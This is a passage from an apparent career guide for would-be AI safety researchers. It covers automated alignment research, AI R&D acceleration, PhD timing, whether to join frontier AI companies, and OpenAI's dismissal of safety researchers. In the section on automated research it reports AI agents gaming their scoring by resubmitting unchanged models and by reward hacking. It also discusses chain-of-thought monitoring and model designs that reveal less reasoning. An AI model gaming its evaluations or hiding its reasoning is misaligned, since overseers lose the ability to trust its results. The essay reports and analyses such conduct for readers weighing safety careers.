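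Four agents first survey the literature. Five others then work in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent reads the survey and a leaderboard of the team's results, picks a method, and writes a short paper describing it before testing it. Another copy of Claude reads the code and rejects the method if it breaks a rule, for instance by training on test questions or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trains the small model for about half an hour on one chip and sends the trained model to a separate program for scoring.

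The score is the share of the safety gap that a method closes. On each benchmark this is (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*), where *b* is the model's score before training, *s* is its score afterwards, and 1 is a perfect score. A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. Each team works on three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combine the results with a geometric mean. A method that closes 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scores zero, although its ordinary average would be 60 per cent. They also reject any method that clearly lowers the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. In effect, they require differential progress, at least on the abilities those tests cover.

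According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the problem. For all ten problems, the leading method also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked for ideas from 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. Each person had up to eight hours to write a proposal, which Chen and colleagues then implemented. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which people proposed something, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

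Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers submitted an idea and never saw its score, while the agents could revise theirs after every result. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so some of it is luck. Anthropic's most striking numbers, for deception, should be read with the same care. The agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the researchers 20 per cent, but the researchers' figure is an average over six people's methods. Anthropic also says Claude's best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human one. A good researcher with two days to run experiments might well have caught up.

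The difference in cost is harder to dispute. An agent costs about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, not including chip rental, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200 for a single untested idea. Even if agents are no better than people at this work, an employer has much less reason to pay a beginner to try variations on a known method.

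Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and 30 from ideas the AI agents chose, and the two groups did about equally well. This is some evidence against the common reassurance that people will supply the ideas and AI the labour. The agents still depended heavily on earlier researchers' work. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods built on one published technique, and in a single run without the literature survey they closed 20.7 per cent of the gap instead of 29.4.

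Some agents also cheated. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged model to get a better score by chance. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 research how to use weak models to supervise the training of stronger ones. The copies recovered 97 per cent of the performance gap, according to OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026), but they also found ways to hack the reward. Someone has to catch this cheating, and for now another AI system does most of the checking.

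The most ambitious test used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This probably overstates Sonnet's performance, because Sonnet was optimising for the same automated audit that produced the score. Anthropic's training also had to address problems outside the ten.

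### The same model on open questions

Opus 4.8 did much worse when nobody could give it a score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works on tables is given unfamiliar data. An agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and rented chips to answer each question and write a paper. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

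The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They found the choice of data and experiments poorly justified, the conclusions unsupported and the writing almost impossible to understand. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

The agents' engineering was excellent. They read a large body of research, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Nine of the 11 colleagues Kirgis et al. surveyed in advance had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

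The agents lacked judgement about the project as a whole. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both tried their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up when those tests failed, and presented the failures as findings. They stopped with more than half of their credit unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but mixed them with trivial complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats, when a competent supervisor would have told them to start again.

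Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, which could do much better. They also say they do not know how much of the work at frontier AI companies is open-ended rather than aimed at improving a score. Still, the contrast with Anthropic's experiment is informative because both used the same model. The model succeeded when a program could grade an attempt within an hour or so, and failed when it had to judge for itself whether an answer was good.

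*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of alignment research is of the second kind. Even if AI agents don't sabotage the work and a solution can be found, the paper argues, some important tasks are "fuzzy" and hard to supervise, so automated research on them could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents spot. For example, an agent might argue that a new model will behave well in situations nobody can test. Human and AI reviewers could both find the argument convincing, and a company would then release the model with unjustified confidence in how it will behave.

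### How much research the companies have automated

Anthropic publishes its own measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). At AL4, AI "leads" by completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at or above AL3, where AI collaborates closely with people, and none was at AL5.

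These figures are self-reported and come from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. The index measures tasks rather than jobs, so an engineer whose tasks all move from AL3 to AL4 still has a job, though her employer may not hire an assistant for her.

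METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) now provides some outside evidence. Staff at METR, a Berkeley non-profit that assesses risks from AI, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they estimated benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They attributed most of the acceleration to AI, used mainly as an assistant to human researchers who remain in control.

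Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model gave a much larger estimate, that it made them about 12 times as productive. This came from informal polls and interviews, and METR had warned in May 2026 that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such surveys. But 12 and 1.9 could both be roughly right. If a project is half programming and half waiting for training runs, and programming becomes 12 times as fast, the whole project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 ≈ 0.54 of the original time, so it is only about 1.8 times as fast.

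Outsiders cannot properly check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

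Some of the gains go to safety. In one week of July 2026, safety work received about 6 per cent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of the share used for AI-driven research. Business Today notes that Anthropic calls these estimates conservative, and that some safety research needs experts more than chips. If so, cheap automated labour could make a human safety researcher more useful for a while, by letting one person test ideas that once needed a team.

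### Young programmers

Most students on the engineering route will need an ordinary software job first, so the wider job market matters to them too. In an August 2026 update to their Stanford "Canaries" study, the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The update's title nevertheless begins "No Widespread Displacement". Such a gap can open without a spike in graduate unemployment, because companies may stop hiring juniors without dismissing anyone, and graduates who would have become programmers may find other work.

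People also disagree about how much of the gap AI has caused. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates rose in 2022, shortly before chatbots became popular. Either could have reduced junior hiring on its own. Whatever the cause, the fallback job in the engineering plan may be harder to get than it was for people who graduated in 2021.

### How long will human research matter?

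METR's report persuaded several well-known researchers that superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, could arrive soon. Luisa Rodriguez collects their reactions in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a piece for 80,000 Hours. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps to build a better successor.) Ryan Greenblatt said the report made him think superintelligence within one to two years was much more likely. Buck Shlegeris put the chance that a company builds it within the next year at about one in three. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop the acceleration in the coming year, though it was not confident.

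At the other end, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in April and May 2026, before METR's report came out. The median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could take over most safety research well before it met that standard, so even if the 2050 forecast is right, research jobs may not be secure until then.

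People who expect slower change object to METR's estimate for several reasons. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that, he finds progress only 1.4 times as fast as before. Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones, so part of it may be Anthropic catching up with competitors. Finally, METR measured tasks that are easy to grade, and agents do best on those tasks.

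Shlegeris replies that METR did not base its conclusion mainly on the public test scores. That is true, but it means readers have to trust evidence they cannot see. The better reason to take the fast view seriously is that the cautious forecasts have been too low. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Even Ord's 1.4 is above that range. However, a factor of 1.4 or 1.9 is far from research without people, and nobody has shown that progress on gradeable tasks will carry over to the kind of question the agents failed on at NeurIPS.

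### The case for switching at once

On 30 November 2026, 80,000 Hours published an appeal by Rodriguez to people who believe superintelligence may be a year or two away. She asks those who could work on AI safety to make a plan that week and apply for several jobs before Christmas. She thinks AI companies could reach a point of no return in the next 12 to 18 months, after which they might have models that nobody can control or switch off. She recommends influencing AI companies, working on policy that can move very fast, and doing safety research that produces results quickly.

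Rodriguez bases part of her argument on a calculation by Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving, which, as Rodriguez discloses, helps fund 80,000 Hours. If only a year remains and switching careers takes three months, a person has nine useful months. Waiting one more month loses 11 per cent of that time. This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that one year remains. With five years left, the same delay would lose one month in 57, or less than 2 per cent.

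The appeal is more convincing for people who can already do the work than for beginners. Its example of someone who switched successfully had run operations at a company for about 15 years. Rodriguez admits that safety organisations want people who can direct themselves and already understand the field, and that many who try to switch drop out when they see how much work it takes. A second-year student with ten hours a week would finish reproducing a first paper around the end of May 2027, with little of the supposed year left. Leaving university to save a few months would be a poor choice for most such students. Applying now for part-time programmes that fit around a degree makes more sense, and these would be worth doing even if AI progress is slower.

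### When does a PhD pay off?

A simple model shows how much the choice between a PhD and direct entry depends on timing. Suppose a student who skips the PhD takes half a year to find a safety job and then produces 1 unit of useful research a year. A student who does a PhD produces 0.5 units a year for five years and 2 units a year after that. Suppose also that human research stops mattering after *T* years.

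Direct entry produces *T* − 0.5 units in total. For *T* above five, the PhD produces 2.5 + 2(*T* − 5), or 2*T* − 7.5. The two are equal when *T* = 7. At five years, direct entry is ahead by 4.5 units to 2.5, and at ten years the PhD is ahead by 12.5 to 9.5. (The PhD also leads when *T* is under a year, but only because the model lets doctoral students start immediately.)

All these numbers are invented, so it is worth changing them one at a time.

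| Change to the model | Years before the PhD moves ahead |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| PhD takes four years | 5.5 |
| PhD takes six years | 8.5 |
| Graduate produces 3 units a year | 6 |
| Graduate produces 1.5 units a year | 9 |
| Student needs an extra year to win a PhD place | 9 |
| Finding a safety job takes two years | 5.5 |
| Direct entrant improves to 1.5 units a year after year five | 9 |
| AI halves the value of the direct entrant's work after year three | 5.7 |

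Fellowships reject most applicants, so two years may be more realistic than half a year for someone with little experience. The quality of the PhD matters even more. If a doctoral student already produces 1 unit a year, as some who work on safety from the start do, the PhD is ahead over any time period.

The seven-year figure is easy to misuse because nobody knows *T*. Suppose a student thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that human research matters for only three years and a 20 per cent chance that it matters for 15. The PhD comes out 1 unit behind in the short case and 8 units ahead in the long case. Its expected advantage is 0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 units, even though the student thinks it will probably come out behind. In this model, the PhD can come out at most 2 units behind, while its possible gain keeps growing with *T*.

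Rodriguez would object that a year of work before a point of no return is worth much more than a year after it. The model can include this. If each unit in the short case counts double, the expected advantage falls to zero, and if it counts for more, direct entry is better. So a student's view of how critical the next few years are can matter as much as the date they expect.

A student who leaves a PhD after a year and takes six months to find a job ends up only half a unit behind one who entered directly. Starting a PhD is therefore less risky than the table suggests, provided the student really would leave.

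### What is worth learning in either case

Designing good evaluations looks valuable whether AI takes over research quickly or slowly. Automated researchers need something to optimise, and Chen and colleagues found that working on a single benchmark did not lead to improvements that generalised. Some dangerous behaviour has no benchmark because it is rare or new. Chen and colleagues suggest building tools that automatically turn a few examples of a new failure into an evaluation, so this work could eventually be automated too. But somebody still has to decide which behaviour matters and whether the test measures it.

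Research taste should also stay useful, at least the kind that means knowing which question is worth asking, which objection is fatal and when to abandon an approach. The NeurIPS agents lacked this kind of taste. Choosing a promising method for a fixed set of benchmarks is a different kind, and it added nothing in Anthropic's experiment. A student can practise the first kind by predicting an experiment's result before running it, and by writing down in advance what would make them give up.

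Programming remains necessary, though writing code quickly is less valuable than it was. Anyone who supervises agents has to recognise when a program's behaviour doesn't match its description. Knowledge of security helps for the same reason. However, monitoring AI systems may not provide many jobs. Mint reports that Anthropic was running about 30,000 agents at any one time in August 2026, and that its monitoring system passed only about 50 cases a week to people.

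Beginners used to develop judgement by running the small experiments that agents now run for a few dollars. They may still have to do some of that work by hand, as medical students still learn to take a pulse. Anthropic's automated research system, which is open source, would make a good student project after that. A student could pick a misbehaviour that the ten categories miss, write two different tests for it, and have an agent spend an evening training a small model to do better on one of them. If the model improves on that test but not on the other, the student can read the agent's code and training data to find out what the model learned instead.

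## Should someone concerned about safety work at a frontier AI company?

The companies that are automating research also offer some of the best-paid safety jobs. A graduate who worries about where that automation is heading could take one of them, take a capabilities job at the same company to gain skills or influence, or work on safety somewhere else. These choices need separate answers because jobs at the same company can have very different effects. For example, one engineer may test whether a model can be tricked into helping an attacker, while another makes the next model cheaper to train.

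80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024) recommends some jobs in safety research, security and company policy. It advises against most other jobs, from model training to marketing, unless the applicant is convinced that the company is a force for good. The guide discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

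### The case for joining

Employees of a frontier AI company can study stronger models than most outsiders can, with more computing power and better-informed colleagues. Some safety work is done only at these companies, such as building safety methods into the models customers use. 80,000 Hours concludes that a few of these jobs are probably among the most useful in the world for people suited to them.

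Some people claim that safety research depends on frontier systems. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives two reasons for believing this: findings about weak models may not hold for models as capable as people, and very capable models could do alignment research themselves. If so, slowing AI development would also slow alignment research, and the delay would add little safety.

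Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still oppose a race to AGI, arguing that developers who put speed first will sacrifice some safety to stay ahead, which makes safety research less likely to work. This is a good reason for a government not to race, but a weaker reason for a safety researcher to avoid a company that is already racing, because the company will train its next model with or without that researcher.

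A more practical objection is that people can study frontier models without joining the companies that build them. Kirgis and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on open research questions, with $3,000 of credit for each question. Some outsiders now have much closer access. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes a deal that gives METR's staff "employee-like access" to Anthropic's offices, hardware and internal tools.

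Outside researchers have limited access to information about frontier models. Anthropic told its employees not to share model architectures with METR because the information might leak. OpenAI ran a similar pilot with METR and Redwood Research, and METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share. An outsider may therefore learn that a new design makes a model harder to monitor only after the company has built it. An employee might know in time to object, which is probably the best reason for at least some safety researchers to work at these companies.

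Influence is harder to count on, and 80,000 Hours says a wish to change a company's culture or decisions should not be a big reason for joining. It thinks Anthropic influenced other companies by publishing a "responsible scaling policy" in 2023, which set out how it would handle more dangerous models and led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies within a year. But this example doesn't show that one employee can influence a company.

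The skills and contacts are more dependable, and people can take them elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gives the example of Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute. Paul Christiano left OpenAI's alignment team for a non-profit and later became head of AI safety at the institute's US counterpart.

### The case against joining

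*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues bluntly against joining a frontier AI company, even to do safety work. According to the post, no company has a workable plan for aligning AI that is smarter than people, and the leading companies spend most of their resources on making systems work rather than making them safe. Because nobody knows how capable a system must be to become catastrophic, the post argues that all of this work is irresponsible on balance. It adds that one more safety researcher is unlikely to improve the odds much, and that a contract might stop the researcher from taking an important discovery elsewhere.

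80,000 Hours agrees that the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies speed up AI development, but thinks some do more to reduce risk than to increase it. Security is the clearest example. Criminals who steal a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so protecting the weights is useful however irresponsible the company is. Alignment research is a less clear case, because a model that does what people want also sells better, as RLHF showed. 80,000 Hours guesses that much of this research still reduces risk overall.

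Some people also argue that faster development isn't always worse. If researchers slow down while the world's stock of chips keeps growing, creating a "hardware overhang", a later breakthrough could use all those chips at once, and society would have less time to adapt. OpenAI has made a related argument for developing and releasing AI quickly, but 80,000 Hours points out that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was also trying to expand the supply of computing power, which undermines the argument in OpenAI's case.

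An engineer who wants to avoid speeding up AI progress can no longer assume that a post-training job is a safe compromise. 80,000 Hours wrote in its 2024 guide that people generally saw post-training as less likely than pre-training to speed up progress towards very powerful AI, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training.

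A respected safety team can also make a company more credible to customers, regulators and job applicants, whether or not executives listen to it. When OpenAI faced criticism in October 2026 for dismissing three safety researchers, it cited its published safety research as evidence of its commitment. Such research can be good science and still serve as publicity. The podcast host Rob Wiblin sees an advantage in companies' dependence on safety staff. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he says companies are afraid that staff will decide they work for "the bad guys", making it harder to keep and hire good people. But staff have this leverage only if they are willing to leave.

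High pay makes leaving difficult. Suppose an engineer receives shares worth $800,000 that become hers in equal parts over four years. If she resigns after 18 months, she gives up $500,000. People call this arrangement "golden handcuffs". She can, however, donate much of her pay. Some people whom 80,000 Hours consulted warned that employees may also come to take risks less seriously because their colleagues do, though an employee may change her mind for good reasons. 80,000 Hours suggests that employees protect their independence by saving enough to quit and staying close to people whose income does not depend on the company.

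She can avoid most of these pressures by working elsewhere. Government institutes, universities and non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research all employ safety researchers, though usually for less money. Some of these employers may hesitate to hire someone who still owns shares in a company they evaluate. Outsiders can also have a large effect. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack did much to reveal its scale, but METR could investigate only because OpenAI let it see internal records.

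### Would someone else take the job?

A common defence of capabilities work is that if one person turned down the job, someone else would do it. Suppose the best applicant would produce 1 unit of work a year and the next-best would produce *r*. If the best applicant declined, the company would still fill the job with probability *q*, so accepting it adds 1 − *qr* units a year on average.

| Would the company fill the post anyway? | Added output if the next applicant is 95% as productive | Added output if the next applicant is 70% as productive |
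|---|---|---|
| Certainly | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Half the time | 0.525 | 0.65 |
| No | 1 | 1 |

If the next applicant is 95 per cent as productive and would certainly get the job, hiring the best applicant adds only 5 per cent of that person's output. If good applicants are scarce and the post would otherwise stay empty, the same person adds 20 times as much.

The calculation must also include what the rejected applicant does next. Suppose she joins a competitor that had an empty post. The first company gains 0.05 units and the competitor gains 0.95, so the industry gains a whole person's output. Or suppose she displaces someone 95 per cent as productive as she is, who in turn displaces a third person 95 per cent as productive as he is, and the third person leaves the industry. The industry then gains 1 unit and loses 0.95³ ≈ 0.86, for a net gain of 0.14, nearly three times the first company's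 gain.

The market for top researchers looks more like the bottom row of the table than the top. The Hans India's *OpenAI Recalibrates to Retain Talent Amid Meta's AI Hiring Spree* reported in 2025 that at least eight prominent researchers had left OpenAI for Meta within a few weeks and that OpenAI was revising its pay in response. Companies would not compete so hard for people they could easily replace. A new graduate competing for a popular junior post is probably easier to replace, but 80,000 Hours points out that an offer is some evidence that the person would do the job better than the next applicant. It adds that, under common-sense morality, people have a strong reason not to do harmful work themselves, even if someone else would do it.

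If this defence holds, it applies to safety jobs too. Safety employers have many junior applicants and few people to supervise them, so a beginner who gets a job may also add only 0.05 units at that organisation. An experienced researcher adds far more, because she can do her own work and supervise juniors the organisation could not otherwise hire.

The best applicant's other options can matter even more. If two safety researchers produce 1 and 0.95 units of work wherever they are employed, and a frontier AI company and a non-profit each have one vacancy, they produce 1.95 units in total whichever of them gets which job. The choice matters only if one of them would be better at a particular job, perhaps because she is more willing to object when something goes wrong. But if the stronger researcher would otherwise have left safety to build shopping websites, and the weaker one could fill either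 post, the stronger researcher's decision to stay adds 1 unit.

### Capabilities work as training

Some people plan to work on capabilities for a few years and then use their skills for safety. Clay's data suggest that few fellows take this route. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours defends the plan by arguing that one more capabilities researcher would add only 1/6,000 to the field, since about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS in 2021. The adviser thinks that what that researcher learns could help safety much more than this small addition would do harm.

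The harm can be estimated in person-years of safety work, the same unit as the benefit. Suppose AI progress is proportional to the number of researchers. One extra person among 6,000, working for two years, would bring later milestones forward by 2/6,000 of a year, or about three hours. If the safety field has 600 people, the technical total in the 2025 count, each would lose that time, for a total loss of 600 × 2/6,000 = 0.2 person-years of work.

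But most NeurIPS authors do not build frontier models. If only 500 people set the pace, one more would bring milestones forward by about a day and a half, and the safety field would lose 2.4 person-years. If the engineer could have spent the two years on safety instead, the field also loses 2 person-years of direct work. The total loss is then 2.2 person-years if 6,000 researchers set the pace and 4.4 if 500 do.

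If the experience makes the engineer 50% more productive in safety, it adds 0.5 units a year. The engineer would then need 4.4 years of later safety work to offset the smaller estimate of the harm and 8.8 years to offset the larger one. If only half of the people who plan to switch ever do, those who switch would have to work in safety twice as long to make up for the rest. These figures probably exaggerate the harm, because chips as well as people limit progress. Still, the plan looks poor for anyone who can already get a safety job or who expects very powerful AI within a few years.

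The plan is more reasonable for someone who cannot get a safety job yet, but there are other places to learn. 80,000 Hours is wary of the adviser's argument because people could use it to justify unethical work, though it does not rule it out. It suggests gaining skills at a company that does not advance the frontier, such as one that builds medical AI products. This advice is more cautious than that in its guide to technical safety careers, where it favours the leading AI companies as places to learn.

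### What happened to OpenAI's safety teams

A safety job can change after someone takes it, as happened on OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI created the team in 2023 to find a way, within four years, to align AI systems smarter than people, and publicly promised it 20 per cent of the company's computing power. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. OpenAI then closed the team and said it would move the members into its other research.

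Leike said the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had come second to "shiny products". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for concern about safety who had recently left, including two whom OpenAI had reportedly fired over alleged leaks. The departures do not prove that safety work at OpenAI got worse, but Leike's complaint about computing power is specific and comes from someone who had led the team.

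PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* reports that OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team later in 2024 and that Miles Brundage, its senior adviser on the subject, left because he thought he could do more outside the company. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, lost two heads in less than a year. OpenAI moved one to research on AI reasoning, and the other became an intern on an OpenAI healthcare team. OpenAI said it had spread the work across several teams under a safety committee.

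The field can still benefit from what Leike learned at OpenAI, since he now helps lead alignment research at Anthropic. The main lesson for a job applicant is that a company can publicly promise resources to a safety team and then fail to deliver them.

### The dismissals of October 2026

The most recent dispute at OpenAI concerns three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper, which Wang co-authored, that urged developers to preserve people's ability to do this.

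According to Hindustan Times, workers at AI companies spent part of summer 2026 discussing AI designs that would reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies not to build them. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar one. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt.

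Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He had argued inside the company that METR would not get enough access, while a senior executive wanted to protect OpenAI's intellectual property. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the records. Korbak says he wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's own messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

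On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October.

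The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason for firing them. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report, Korbak says the company put nothing in writing but objected to how he had communicated with METR. He wrote in a post printed by The Indian Express (2026) that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed OpenAI had fired him for raising concerns about monitoring. Balesni says the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to mean it suspected him of leaking.

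Wang says OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's email. According to Financial Express, she said that OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and that its IT staff did not remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately. OpenAI later told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself, which makes the reason for her dismissal even less clear. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

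In a statement on 9 October, printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. It also alleged a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the researchers' open letter, and denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. The company told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

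OpenAI has not publicly said what the information was, who received it, which rule each person broke, or why the three cases ended at the same hour. On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they wanted answers by 13 November.

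The firings have a plausible innocent explanation. A company that has just had a serious leak will want to know who has been talking to outsiders, and automatically deleted messages make that harder. Korbak replies that deleting messages is a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Even Balesni said part of him wished that the cause was a badly run investigation, paranoia and lack of sleep, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

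The researchers' suspicion is also reasonable. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi compares their case with that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024 for allegedly leaking a document. Aschenbrenner says the document was harmless and that OpenAI really fired him for taking security concerns to the board. His case makes it more believable that OpenAI's stated reason in 2026 was a pretext, but it is not evidence of what happened then.

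Whatever OpenAI's motive was, the case shows that a safety researcher can lose a job partly because of how they talk to outsiders, even if talking to them is part of the job. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders. In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, to keep its promise to let auditors work inside the company, and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations.

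### When insiders have changed a decision

Staff can overrule a company's board when nearly all of them want the same thing, but safety staff are usually a small minority. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023. Transformer reports that 95 per cent of staff signed a letter demanding that the directors reinstate him and resign, and Altman returned. Leike and three other people known for their concern about safety appear not to have signed.

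Google's employees won a narrower victory in 2018, when the company gave up a project to analyse drone images for the Pentagon after staff protested, according to a Washington Post report relayed by the Lebanese news site Lebanon24. But the protest did not settle Google's policy for good. The company later loosened its limits on military AI, and in 2024 it fired employees who had protested in its offices against its work with Israel.

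80,000 Hours says OpenAI more recently made "meaningful clarifications and commitments" after employees raised concerns about its political activities, but does not say what they were. Anthropic also promised to rewrite part of a draft federal law that would have stopped American states from regulating many AI risks. Most of the pressure Wiblin describes was public criticism online, so it is unclear how much Anthropic's own staff contributed. He also thinks the promised changes leave the main problem in place, because states still could not halt dangerous training.

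Insiders were less successful when their request threatened a deadline. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time, according to the lawmakers' letter, which cites the New York Times. OpenAI has since said that new monitors, run on records of the attack, raised an alarm more than 30 hours ahead. Detecting a known attack is easier than detecting a new one, but the result suggests that the employees were asking for something useful.

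These cases are a biased sample because outsiders rarely hear about an objection that a manager quietly accepts. They still suggest that an employee is more likely to achieve a change that is easy for the company to make, or that many colleagues support, than one that would delay a release.

### What contracts let people say

Companies have a good reason to protect secrets with confidentiality clauses, since a leaked model design, for example, could help competitors build more powerful systems. Non-disparagement clauses, which stop a person from criticising the company even using public information, are much harder to justify at a company that says it welcomes debate about safety.

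Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* reports that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred people from admitting it existed, according to 80,000 Hours. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said he gave up his shares so he could criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after a public outcry.

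Google DeepMind's British contracts became a similar issue in October 2026. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that two researchers who had resigned over military work revealed a clause barring them from criticising Google for life. One of them, Andreas Kirsch, said he had formally complained about it in September without result. Dozens of staff then discussed the clause on an internal messaging platform.

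On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause barring criticism of Google against people who leave. A few days later, a spokesperson said that Google had recently changed its contracts for new employees so that the restriction applies only while they work there. Existing contracts have not changed. British law overrides such clauses for some disclosures in the public interest, but one employee told the Washington Post that the wording could still intimidate people. A student joining in 2029 should therefore read the contract and not rely on an executive's past statement about enforcement.

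### Questions to ask before accepting an offer

An applicant has the most bargaining power between receiving an offer and signing it. Specific questions are the most useful, because almost any company will say it takes safety seriously.

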